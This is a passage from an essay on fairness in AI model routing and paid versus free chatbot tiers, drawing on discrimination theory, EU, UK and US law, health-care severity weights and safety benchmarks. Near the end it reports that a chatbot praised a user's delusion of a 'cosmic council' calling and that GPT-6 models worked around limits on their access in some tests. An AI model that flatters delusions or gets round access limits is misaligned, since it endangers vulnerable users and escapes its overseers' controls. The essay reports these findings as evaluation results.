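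In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Benjamin Eidelson argues that the central wrong lies in the decision-maker's reasoning. People show disrespect when they give someone's interests too little weight, or when they judge someone by group membership and ignore how that person has shaped their own life. A router has no attitudes, so on this view we should judge the company's reasoning. A company that did not foresee the effect of a length rule may have made an innocent mistake. It has less excuse if it never checks, because Koul's routing test needs only pairs of sentences, not model answers. If the company would have fixed the same fault at once for standard English speakers, leaving it in place is disrespectful even if no answer gets worse.

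Sophia Moreau, in *Faces of Inequality* (2020), argues that no single wrong explains every case of discrimination. It can give a group an inferior social status. It can restrict what she calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to live without constantly weighing how others will react to a trait such as one's race. It can also deny people a basic good they need to be equal members of society.

Moreau's second wrong fits the router best. Someone who learns that short questions get a weak model may start rewriting everything in standard English, which takes effort even if the answers turn out the same. A slightly weaker chatbot probably does not deny anyone a basic good when the question is about a television programme, but it might when the user has no other source of medical or legal advice.

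Harmless misrouting alone gives users a fairly weak complaint, much of which depends on what the company knows. The company can't be sure the misrouting is harmless until it tests the rule. After testing, it knows that the rule misroutes one group more often, and it needs a reason to keep the rule if a fairer one would cost little.

### The law on services

European Union law prohibits indirect discrimination by race or ethnic origin in services open to the public. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A 2004 directive applies a similar test to sex. In 2008 the European Commission proposed extending this protection to religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but the proposal needs every member state's agreement and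 was blocked for years.

In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice said that the particular disadvantage a neutral rule causes a group does not have to be serious. The case concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed meters about six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, to prevent tampering, but at a normal height elsewhere. The EU court told the national court to consider whether the company could have prevented tampering in a less harmful way.

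A learner of English would have a harder time with a claim about a router. Language is not a protected characteristic in these directives, so the learner would have to connect language to ethnic origin. In 2017 the same court held that country of birth alone is not enough to establish ethnic origin.

British law uses a similar test. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a rule close to the one Jones and colleagues studied. In its example, a loan officer sees an algorithm's prediction about an applicant only if the prediction is sufficiently certain, so officers more often decide without one when the applicant is from a group with little data. Sargeant and colleagues think this is probably not direct discrimination, because uncertainty is too loosely connected to race or sex. But it could be indirect discrimination, and they argue that a slower and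 less consistent process is itself a disadvantage.

If a court accepted this for routers, a user might not have to prove that any particular answer was worse, and the company would have to justify the rule. Saving compute is probably a legitimate aim, but a court would also ask whether the rule achieves it and whether a less discriminatory rule would work as well. It would be hard to defend a router that performs no better than random choice.

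Federal law in the United States gives users of a private chatbot much less protection. An 1866 civil rights law prohibits racial discrimination in contracts, but claimants have to prove that the discrimination was intentional. Part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers programmes that receive federal money, but in 2001 the Supreme Court decided that private individuals cannot sue under that part over disparate impact alone. Stronger rules apply to housing and employment.

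Federal enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its regulations on federally funded programmes. Some states have moved in the opposite direction. New Jersey adopted disparate-impact rules under its own law in December 2025. They cover housing, lending and public accommodations, although it is unclear whether a chatbot would count as a public accommodation.

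### Fairer routers

One remedy is to use a better proxy. For example, a router could ignore function words when it measures length. This would address the mechanism that Koul describes, but nobody appears to have tested it. In some cases, switching to a readability formula would only reverse the bias.

More sophisticated routers are still poor at predicting which questions need which model. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, calculated how much accuracy a perfect choice among eight small models would add on four tests. The best router that used only the prompt achieved 7.5% to 14.4% of this gain. One reason, according to *The Routing Plateau* (2026), is that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall, not which one will succeed on a particular hard question. When a router's predictions are this imprecise, its mistakes can easily fall more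 heavily on one group.

A company can also limit the inequality directly. Hossen and colleagues ranked questions by confidence within each language and sent the same share from every language to the larger model. This removed the gap in access with little loss of overall accuracy. Accuracy could still differ between languages because the models handled some better than others.

Chen tested a similar constraint for topics. Among requests of a given length, the router sends the same share of each topic to the strong model, still picking the highest-scoring requests within each topic first. On a benchmark, this changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and lowered costs by 2% to 4%. The largest remaining gap was about 6 points for RouteLLM, down from 42.

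Requests have to be grouped correctly. When Chen treated four sensitive subjects as a single group, RouteLLM switched from sending too few medical questions to the strong model to sending too many, while psychology questions remained at a disadvantage. Matching requests by length would also be a mistake for correcting the bias that Koul found. It would compare a short question in African American English with other short questions, even though the same question in standard English might be longer. The router could pass this test while still penalising the dialect.

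In *Fair and Carbon-Aware LLM Routing for Web Services*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a router that tries to reduce carbon emissions while treating groups of users fairly. Koul summarises their concern as the risk that saving energy leaves users in some regions or languages with worse service. The router includes a term that balances model capacity across groups of users, so it can't make all its savings by giving one group worse service. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared this router with their own in *Context Is Not Free*, but they had to leave out the fairness term because their conversation records did not identify users' groups.

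Commercial providers often lack this information too, and users may not want a company to infer their ethnicity from their grammar, even to treat them more fairly. The inference may also be wrong. In Chen's tests on real conversations, almost half of the gap remained when a cheap classifier's labels for medical requests replaced accurate ones. A provider can avoid labelling its users by testing the router on matched sentences before release, as Koul did, and adjusting it until the moves up and down are roughly equal.

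Equal access to the strong model may still leave one group with poor answers. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, propose a minimum quality for each group instead of one average for everyone. For every group *s*, the router has to satisfy

*average answer quality in s ≥ Qₛ*,

where *Qₛ* is the minimum for that group. They show why an overall average is not enough with a cheap model that answers 99% of requests correctly but fails every question about one kind of medicine interaction. If the strong model is always right, sending everything to the cheap one preserves 99% of the quality while failing everyone who asks about that interaction. For requests like these, Elbakoury and colleagues recommend a fixed rule that always uses the strong model.

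A group can meet its minimum while some people in it still get bad answers, so the company has to choose the groups carefully. A minimum may also be higher than any available model can reach. On Koul's questions, Claude scored 60.2% in standard English, but even Claude scored only 48.4% in Indian English, so no choice among the three models could have been expected to bring Indian English up to 60.2%.

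Better training can remove part of the problem before the router makes any choice. Jones and colleagues also tested classifiers trained to reach similar accuracy in every group. When these classifiers abstained on uncertain cases, accuracy improved for all groups, including the one that had previously done worst. This method requires group labels only during training, so a developer could apply it to dialects using a labelled collection of texts, without classifying users by dialect.

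## Priority for the worse off and a minimum for everyone

Elbakoury and colleagues propose a minimum answer quality for each group, which is one view of what a company owes the people it serves worst. Philosophers have developed several others. *Strict equality* is the view that everyone should have the same. *Prioritarianism* is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. *Maximin*, short for "maximise the minimum", is the view that the worst-off person should be made as well off as possible. *Sufficiency* is the view that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same.

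These views often agree in practice, since most favour helping someone who has very little. They disagree in the following invented case. Three people rely on a chatbot for medical advice, and the company can run the service in five ways. The table gives the quality of each person's answers out of 100, where 50 is good enough to act on safely.

| Plan | Ines | Jomo | Kit | View that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
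| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | Strict equality |
| 2 | 44 | 45 | 46 | Maximin |
| 3 | 25 | 55 | 55 | Sufficiency |
| 4 | 40 | 48 | 70 | Prioritarianism |
| 5 | 15 | 49 | 100 | Utilitarianism |

Plan 5 is best under utilitarianism because its total of 164 is the highest. Under maximin, the best plan is the one whose lowest score is 44, since every other plan has a lower minimum. Plan 3 is best under sufficiency because two people have enough, although Ines does badly. If sufficiency instead meant minimising the total shortfall below 50, plan 4 would be best. Plan 1 is best under strict equality, even though all three people would be better off under plan 2.

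Prioritarians also have to decide how much extra weight to give benefits to worse-off people. Suppose that the moral value of a score is its square root. If the company moves from plan 5 to plan 4, Ines gains 25 points and the other two lose a total of 31. But Ines's gain adds about 2.5 to the total value and the others' losses subtract only about 1.7, so plan 4 is better.

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, used an analogy to distinguish prioritarianism from egalitarianism. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, a prioritarian gives extra weight to Ines because her answers are bad, and would do so even if Kit did not exist, whereas an egalitarian objects to the gap between her answers and Kit's.

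Maximin is associated with Rawls, whose *difference principle* allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group. Rawls argued that people choosing their society's rules without knowing their own place in it would protect themselves against ending up at the bottom. Parfit treats the principle as an extreme form of prioritarianism, in which the worst off have absolute priority. But Rawls applied the difference principle only to the basic structure of society, alongside other principles that guarantee equal liberty and opportunity, so his theory doesn't imply that a company should run a chatbot by maximin.

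Harry Frankfurt defended sufficiency in the 1987 essay "Equality as a Moral Ideal". In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, and there are only 40 units. If they share it equally, each gets four units and all ten die. Giving five units each to eight of them saves those eight.

### The levelling-down objection

Plan 1 in the table makes everyone equal by making everyone worse off than under plan 2. Parfit's *levelling-down objection* starts from cases like this. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be in one way good, even when the better off lose and nobody gains. It would then be in one way better to blind everyone who can see than to leave only some people blind, which many people find absurd.

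Hardly any egalitarians would blind anyone for the sake of equality, because they value well-being too. Parfit calls egalitarians *moderate* if they think that extra inequality never makes things worse on balance when it harms nobody, and *strong* if they think it sometimes does. The difference matters when an AI company has an upgrade that improves answers in English but doesn't change those in Odia. A strong egalitarian might oppose releasing it. A moderate would accept the release but regret the wider gap, and a prioritarian would regret only that the Odia answers hadn't improved too. Rawls gives conflicting answers about such cases. Parfit argues that Rawls's theory should favour the upgrade, since people who might turn out to be English speakers would not give up a gain just to stop others getting ahead.

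In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin replies that the objection relies on an assumption he calls the Slogan, which says that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He asks us to imagine an afterlife in which the worst sinners do better than the saints. The saints get what they deserve and the sinners get far more than they deserve, so nobody has lost anything. Most people still think something about this is bad. If they are right, the Slogan is false, and inequality could also be bad without being bad for anyone.

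Temkin adds the philosopher Ingmar Persson's argument that prioritarians don't fully accept the thinking behind the Slogan either. They believe that giving ten points to Ines improves the world more than giving ten to Kit, although both would gain the same amount. So they too judge outcomes by something besides how much people benefit.

Temkin's reply weakens the objection but doesn't establish that equality is valuable in itself. Someone can believe that murderers deserve less than saints without seeing anything bad about Kit's good answers, since Kit did nothing wrong to get them. Temkin accepts the uncomfortable implication that a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is, but he thinks other values easily outweigh this.

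A complaint against a company doesn't have to assume that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit describes a view on which people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. An Odia speaker could make this claim without wanting English answers to get worse.

Some cases that look like levelling down do benefit someone. If two people apply for the same job, giving one of them extra help with the application letter reduces the other's chances, so withdrawing that help would benefit the other applicant. Medical advice is usually different, because one person's illness doesn't get worse when a stranger learns how to treat their own.

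### Priority and equal quality in the two-group example

In the two-group example from "Spending compute where it helps most", answer quality can never exceed 0.9 for group A or 0.6 for group B. One person from each group shares four units of compute. A simple way to give B priority is to multiply its quality by a weight *w* before adding the two together. If A gets *a* units and B gets *b*, the weighted total is largest when

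*0.9 × e^−a = w × 0.6 × e^−b*, so *b − a* = ln(*w* / 1.5).

When *w* is 1.5, the logarithm is zero and A and B get equal shares. A provider that divides compute equally is therefore already acting as if B's quality counted 1.5 times as much as A's. The table compares the equal division with three others.

| Division | Compute for A | Compute for B | Quality for A | Quality for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
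| Largest total | 2.20 | 1.80 | 0.801 | 0.501 |
| Equal shares | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.778 | 0.519 |
| B's quality counts double | 1.86 | 2.14 | 0.759 | 0.530 |
| Equal quality | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.570 | 0.570 |

Counting B's quality double makes only a small difference to either group. A fixed weight is a simplification, since on Parfit's view B's extra weight should shrink as its answers improve. Equalizing quality takes much more from A, which loses 0.21 compared with equal shares, while B gains only 0.05. This division would maximize a weighted total only if B's quality counted about 11 times as much as A's.

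Maximin also recommends equal quality here, because B remains the worst off until its quality matches A's. Even with a larger budget of ten units, equal quality would give A about 1.1 units and B about 8.9, and both would still be just below 0.6. B's last six or so units would raise its quality by only 0.03, while the same units could have brought A close to 0.9.

Compute alone is a poor remedy when training has set a group's limit. Raising B's limit to 0.9 through better training would give B about five times the gain it gets from equal quality, and A would lose nothing compared with equal shares. But training can take months, and the provider has to divide its compute in the meantime. A modest weight for B seems reasonable until then, since A would lose so little.

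### How England and Norway weight severity

Health services have had to choose numbers for this kind of weight. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for new medicines, and it measures their benefit in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half that quality of life. Since 2022 NICE has given extra weight to QALYs for patients with severe conditions.

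*A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024, updated September 2026) explains the method. NICE compares the QALYs patients can expect under current treatment with those that people of the same age and sex can normally expect. The *absolute shortfall* is the number of QALYs lost, and the *proportional shortfall* is the share lost. If the two give different weights, NICE uses the higher one.

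| Weight | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.85 | Less than 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 QALYs |

In Wailoo's simplified example, 20-year-olds would normally live to 80 in full health, but a disease leaves them with 50 years at half quality. They can expect 25 QALYs instead of 60, a loss of 35, or 58%. NICE discounts future years by 3.5% a year, which reduces the loss to between 13 and 14 QALYs and puts these patients in the middle category, with a weight of 1.2. A 75-year-old with an aggressive cancer who can expect half a QALY instead of eight would get the same weight because the proportional shortfall is 94%.

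The weights affect how much the NHS will pay. NICE now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, so a weight of 1.7 in effect raises the upper figure to £59,500. *NICE’s new methods* criticises the routine use of such weights because it raises the threshold for certain technologies. The extra money would otherwise have paid for other patients' care. Following a public consultation, NICE recommended more research into who these patients are, so that the loss of care doesn't fall unfairly on vulnerable groups.

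Norway has considered benefit, resource use and severity together since its parliament approved a white paper on the subject in 2016. The health service may pay more for the same benefit when a condition is more severe, but officials balance the three criteria by judgement rather than a fixed formula. For new medicines, they measure severity by the number of good years lost and don't discount future years. In 2015, an expert group led by the health economist Jon Magnussen had proposed six levels of severity, with a cost limit three times as high for the most severe level as for the least. Wailoo's 20-year-olds would be in the top level, which starts at 20 lost years, while the 75-year-old with cancer would be in the lower half.

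Critics object that Norway's measure favours the young, because older people have fewer years to lose. The proportional shortfall partly protects older patients in England from this problem. *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, by Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, reports that people older than about 62 could not normally lose 12 discounted QALYs, and that every decision with an absolute shortfall above 18 concerned patients whose average age was under 20. Norway's reliance on judgement lets officials consider things that a formula leaves out, but it makes it harder for patients to check that officials treat similar conditions alike.

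NICE's numbers have a different weakness, because NICE set them largely to fit a budget. An earlier rule gave extra weight to treatments that extended life for people with less than two years to live. NICE chose the new weights and cut-offs to keep the average weight per decision about the same. Wailoo and colleagues found that it did stay about the same, at 1.116 across 464 earlier decisions and 1.125 across 91 decisions under the new rule. Their finding is evidence against drug companies' complaints that NICE was using the weights less than expected, although several of the researchers work for NICE. But it doesn't support the claim that a severely ill patient's QALY is worth 1.7 times as much as anyone else's.

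OHE's *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales* criticises NICE for explaining little about how it set the cut-offs and weights. NICE plans no immediate changes, but it does plan a survey that could test whether the cut-offs and weights match public values. It also monitors the average weight and, according to the papers for a NICE *Board meeting*, would investigate if the average fell below 1.10 for two quarters in a row.

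NICE's weights would do little for group B. A weight of 1.2 would give B 1.89 of the four units, still less than an equal share, and a weight of 1.7 would give it 2.06. These weights can have a large effect in health care because they often determine whether patients get a treatment at all, whereas a chatbot provider can move compute in small amounts.

### Who counts as worse off

Giving extra weight to the worse off helps only if the provider knows who they are. In 2014 a Norwegian commission led by the physician and ethicist Ole Frithjof Norheim proposed giving priority to people who lose the most health over their whole lives, including through past illness. After objections, the government chose a measure that counts only present and future health. England's NICE also leaves out past health, so someone ill since childhood gets no extra weight for those years in either country.

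Parfit distinguishes between people who are worse off over their whole lives, people who are worse off now, and people with the most urgent needs. He imagines a choice between two public programmes. One would slightly relieve a painful illness that sometimes affects the rich, and the other would pay for seaside holidays or sports grounds for the poor, who would benefit more. Choosing the first puts an urgent need ahead of people who are worse off overall. Parfit doesn't think this choice is absurd, but he says it isn't egalitarian in any way.

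A busy chatbot provider faces a similar choice when a rich lawyer asks about chest pain and a poor student asks for a wedding speech. A rule that favours people whose lives are worse overall might put the speech first, and it would require the provider to know each user's income, health and history. The provider should instead prioritise single requests by what is at stake in each one, as a triage nurse would.

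A person's group is a poor guide to whether they need help with a particular request. A well-off doctor who speaks excellent English may write in Odia, and an English-speaking parent may have nobody else to ask about a sick child. If the provider gave every Odia request extra weight, the parent might have to wait while the doctor benefited.

But the group is the right unit for decisions about training and testing. All Odia speakers depend on the same tokeniser and much of the same training text, and testers can't identify a fault that affects the whole language from one bad answer. A company can spend more on improving Odia without learning anything about the people who write in it. Making up for a lifetime of disadvantage is mainly a task for governments, which can use taxes, schools and health care.

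### A floor for safety

A *safety floor* applies the idea of sufficiency to protection. It is a standard of safety that no request may fall below, whatever language it is in and however easy it looks to a router. (Whether people who pay nothing are owed this minimum is a question for "Better answers and safeguards for those who pay".)

The minimum has to apply to the protection people get, not the compute they receive. A guarantee of 300 tokens per reply would not have helped the Odia-speaking parent in the earlier example, whose answer broke off before the overdose warning. The company also cannot rely on user satisfaction to show that the minimum has been met. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) describes Frankfurt's idea of "enough" as reasonable contentment, which may vary with a person's aims and circumstances. A parent may be content with an answer that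 gives the wrong dose. For medicines, a better standard might be that acting on the answer is no riskier than following the leaflet in the box.

No company can promise that every answer will meet such a standard, so the floor has to be a maximum failure rate for each language and type of request. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a company needs about 3,000 randomly chosen test prompts without a single failure. For 40 languages, someone would have to check about 120,000 answers. A test with 315 prompts, the number that Zhang and colleagues took from MultiJail, could show only that the rate is below about one in 100.

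The compute needed to meet the floor depends mainly on how close the floor is to the best the model can do. The next table uses the same two groups and four units to show what is left for A once B has reached the floor.

| Floor | Compute B needs | Compute left for A | Quality for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.79 | 2.21 | 0.801 |
| 0.55 | 2.48 | 1.52 | 0.702 |
| 0.57 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.570 |
| 0.60 | Unreachable | – | – |

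A floor of 0.50 leaves A no worse off, because B already reaches it when the provider maximises the total. If the floor rises to 0.55, A loses about 0.10. At a floor of 0.57, A only just meets the standard. B cannot reach 0.60 with any amount of compute. If the provider had only one unit to share, it could not meet even a floor of 0.50, because A and B together need about 2.6 units to reach it.

Failing to answer should also count as falling below the floor. If a company blocked medical questions in a language where its model can't meet the floor, it would prevent dangerous answers, but a person with an urgent question would get no help. For the most common emergencies, the company could pay doctors and translators to prepare short replies in each language, with local emergency numbers. These would use almost no compute. Rarer questions would still need a better model, or a clear warning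 that the answer may be unreliable and advice on where else to ask.

The main objection to any threshold is that it gives no weight to people just above it. With a floor of 50 out of 100, a company could spend its whole budget on raising one person from 49 to 50 when the same money would have raised a thousand others from 51 to 90. *Why not More Equality?* explains that egalitarians find sufficiency puzzling because it tolerates some inequalities among people who have enough, even if no special reason, such as effort or choice, justifies them.

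NICE's cut-offs show that the exact line can be arbitrary. Wailoo and colleagues mention a drug combination for an advanced lung cancer that would probably have received extra weight under the earlier rule but received none under the new one, because the patients' proportional shortfall was slightly below 0.85.

However, priority for the worse off seems less important once everyone is doing well. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, objects that prioritarianism can put small benefits for people who are well off ahead of substantial benefits for people who are even better off. If one user's answers are excellent and another's are nearly perfect, the first user has no urgent claim to better answers.

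The objection about people just above the line is strong if the floor is all a company owes its users, but much weaker if the company also gives some extra weight to badly served people above it. A user at 51 then still has a claim to better answers, though a less urgent one than a user at 20 has. Missing the floor by a little should also count for less than missing it by a lot. Otherwise, a company that reports only how many languages pass could improve those just below the floor first and leave Khmer, Lao and Somali until last.

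## Better answers and safeguards for those who pay

People who pay for ChatGPT get a stronger model than people who don't. Whether this wrongs anyone depends largely on what free users go without, which could be speed, a better answer or protection from harm. OpenAI has changed the split between free and paid access several times in a year.

| Date | Free users | Plus and Pro subscribers |
|---|---|---|
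| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant, with no automatic switch to reasoning | Automatic switching continues |
| July 2026, for health questions | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, with unlimited text chats and a "Think" button | GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slider for reasoning effort |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |

The prices OpenAI charges software developers give some idea of the gap. A million output tokens cost $0.50 with GPT-6 Luna and $10 with GPT-6 Sol, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026). The newest Astra model, which OpenAI released to subscribers in November for professional work and programming, costs $40, as Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. A subscriber's answer can therefore cost 20 or even 80 times as much per token as a free user's. (Prices include a profit margin, so the difference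 in OpenAI's own costs may not be the same.)

A paid plan doesn't always include a better model. Subscribers to Go, the cheapest one, get the same Luna model as free users. More expensive plans also offer more use and faster service. In its release notes, OpenAI lists up to three hours a day of its full voice model for Plus subscribers, 15 hours for those who pay $100 a month and no limit for those who pay $200. A $500 plan introduced in September adds a faster version of Astra.

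Anthropic makes a similar division, with neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor its cybersecurity programme open to people on the free plan.

### The end of automatic routing for free users

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its router automatically sent some free users' questions to a reasoning model. Altman said this raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. OpenAI ended automatic switching for the Free and Go plans in December. These users could still choose reasoning themselves, but few had done so before the router launched.

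OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat. A source familiar with the situation said the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning could take minutes. The Decoder adds that reasoning also costs OpenAI more.

Preference is probably only part of the explanation. Plus and Pro subscribers also had to wait for reasoning, yet OpenAI kept the router for them until September 2026. People who pay may be more willing to wait, but they also bring in money to cover the extra compute. A general preference for speed is also a poor guide to what people want when they ask unusual questions. Someone who wants quick answers about recipes might gladly wait a minute for an answer about the side effects of chemotherapy.

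The rollback also ended the router's special handling of free users who seemed to be in distress. They may have lost little, because OpenAI had already started sending many such messages to a quick model in October. The company also said GPT-5.2 Instant, the new default, scored better on safety tests.

Free users later lost all access to OpenAI's strongest reasoning models. The Think button gives Luna more time but doesn't switch to a stronger model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users*.

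### Safety scores for the free and paid models

In August 2026 OpenAI published test results for Luna and Sol side by side. The first three rows of the table give the percentage of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies in long conversations where a simulated user tries to draw out unsafe replies. The last two rows give scores out of 100 on health questions, adjusted for answer length. HealthBench Professional covers questions that clinicians ask in their work.

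| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (previous model) | GPT-5.6 Luna (free) | GPT-5.6 Sol (paid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1 | 97.7 | 98.1 |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9 | 96.5 | 96.1 |
| Self-harm | 96.7 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

Luna was about as safe as Sol in these conversations, even though it is smaller and much cheaper. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings and without the live service's extra safeguards. The similar scores therefore suggest that good safety training can work in a cheap model without much extra compute.

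Both models gave unsafe replies about self-harm more often than the one they replaced, with the share rising from 3.3% to 8.9% for Luna and 9.9% for Sol. These tests, too, use deliberately difficult cases. OpenAI describes Sol's worse result as statistically significant, but says it saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users.

Answer quality differed more between the plans. Luna was 1.7 points behind on general health questions but almost ten points behind on the clinicians' questions. In June the free model had roughly matched OpenAI's slower models on its hardest health tests, but by late July subscribers had GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) calls the company's strongest model yet for health. Free users could also connect their medical records to ChatGPT, but a weaker model read them.

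The gap in factual accuracy between Luna and Sol was smaller where mistakes are most dangerous. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, replies with at least one factual error were 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol. On two other sets of factual questions, Luna reduced errors by about 30% and Sol by about 60%.

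OpenAI replaced both models in October. 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Luna's score fell from 0.927 to 0.734 on one test for users under 18, which covers whether a model lets teenagers become too emotionally dependent on it. This compares the new Luna with the previous one, not with Sol, so it doesn't measure a gap between plans. But the drop matters to teenagers on the free plan, many of whom can't buy a subscription for themselves.

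Other October results directly compare the two plans' models. When users tried to override the instructions a model's operator had given it, Sol resisted 99.99% of the time and Luna 99.79%. Luna failed about 20 times as often, though the difference is only about two attempts in 1,000. Luna, the cheaper model, did better in a test of whether models work around limits on their access. It worked around them in 15.9% of cases, compared with 28% for Sol.

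### Replies to signs of psychosis

An earlier experiment did find a difference in safety between free and paid versions. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Psychotic Prompts* (JAMA Psychiatry), Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to signs of psychosis, a condition in which a person loses touch with reality. They wrote 79 messages that someone with psychosis might send, and for each one a control message of similar length and structure but without psychotic content.

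On 28 and 29 August 2025, Shen and colleagues sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5 Auto, then the default for subscribers; GPT-4o, the previous paid default; and the free version available without an account. Two clinicians rated each of the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had written it. When the clinicians disagreed, the researchers rounded the average towards the more favourable rating, according to the notes to their published data.

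In *From the Editor*, Gratzer describes how ChatGPT answered a message from a person who said a "cosmic council" had appointed them to guide humanity into a new era. ChatGPT called this "an incredible—and profound—calling" and suggested priorities.

Shen and colleagues compared the *odds* of a less appropriate rating. If something has a probability *p*, its odds are

*p / (1 − p)*.

The odds of a less appropriate rating were 25.84 times as high for psychotic messages as for control messages on the free version, and an implied 8.53 times as high on GPT-5 Auto.

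It is easy to misread the first number as a comparison between free and paid ChatGPT, especially from a headline such as that of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. The Washington Times (2026) gave 26 as the figure for ChatGPT overall. In fact it compares two kinds of message sent to the same free version. To compare the versions, we have to divide one ratio by the other:

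*25.84 / 8.53 ≈ 3.0*.

The extra odds of a bad reply to a psychotic message were therefore about three times as high on the free version as on GPT-5 Auto. Even this sounds larger than the difference a user would notice. Suppose that 5% of control messages get a less than fully appropriate reply on both versions, which means odds of about 0.053. Multiplying by 25.84 gives odds of 1.36, or a probability of 58%. Multiplying by 8.53 gives odds of 0.45, or 31%. The free version would then respond badly a little less than twice as often. (The 5% is invented.)

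The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 12.45 to 53.66 for the free version and from 3.05 to 23.84 for GPT-5 Auto. Although these intervals overlap, the interval for the direct comparison runs from about 1.5 to 6, which excludes equality. The free version was probably worse, but the difference could be small or large.

Shen and colleagues sent each message only once to each version, which makes the results less reliable. They also tested single messages, whereas many reported cases of harm involved very long conversations. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the study may therefore underestimate the problem. The researchers tested the free version without an account, so people signed in to a free account may have received different replies.

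The threefold difference doesn't describe the service people use now, because OpenAI has retired the tested models from ChatGPT. Before retiring them, OpenAI had already reduced undesirable replies in conversations about distress by 65% to 80% with an October 2025 update, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* cites simulations in which GPT-5.2 Instant, which became the free default, was more likely to challenge delusional beliefs.

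The experiment still raises concern about who is put at risk when a free version is less safe. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2026) notes that people at risk of psychosis may be overrepresented among the poor. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it had in late 2025. If many of them can't afford a subscription, a large share of the people who most need protection would have only the free plan's weaker safeguards.

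### Health answers from three OpenAI models

*AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026), a study from the University of Augsburg, suggests that paying more does not always get users a better answer. Scherr had GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-chat and GPT-5.2-thinking answer questions on 11 health topics. Half the questions mentioned a social media influencer. He ran every combination 20 times, which produced 1,320 answers, and used software to measure their length, readability, tone and signs of bias. Easier text gets a higher readability score, and guidelines recommend a score of roughly 60 to 80 for text written for patients.

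| Model | Average length in words | Average readability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 227 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 305 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 423 | 42.8 |

GPT-4o had the most positive tone and GPT-5.2-thinking the least. GPT-5.2-thinking had the highest bias scores and GPT-5.2-chat the lowest. Scherr concludes that free users' answers differ from subscribers' but are not simply worse.

The study can't show whether free users are worse off, because it didn't measure accuracy, and a short, warm answer can still recommend the wrong dose. The bias scores are also doubtful evidence. The software was meant to measure six kinds of bias, including gender and repetition, but the scores rose and fell almost together, and the choice of model explained only about 3% to 4% of their variation. Scherr cautions that the scores don't confirm actual bias.

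It is also unclear whether GPT-4o represents the free plan. Scherr describes it as a free model until February 2026, but by then only paying subscribers could still choose older models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). The closest comparison to free and paid service in early 2026 is between GPT-5.2-chat and GPT-5.2-thinking, respectively. Their answers were almost equally readable, and those from GPT-5.2-thinking were about 40% longer, which many patients might not want.

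Scherr reports that no answer reached the recommended reading level, but the paper's scores go up to 70.2, so at least one answer seems to have reached it. On average, both free and paying users still got health advice that many people would struggle to read.

### Is a weaker free service better than none?

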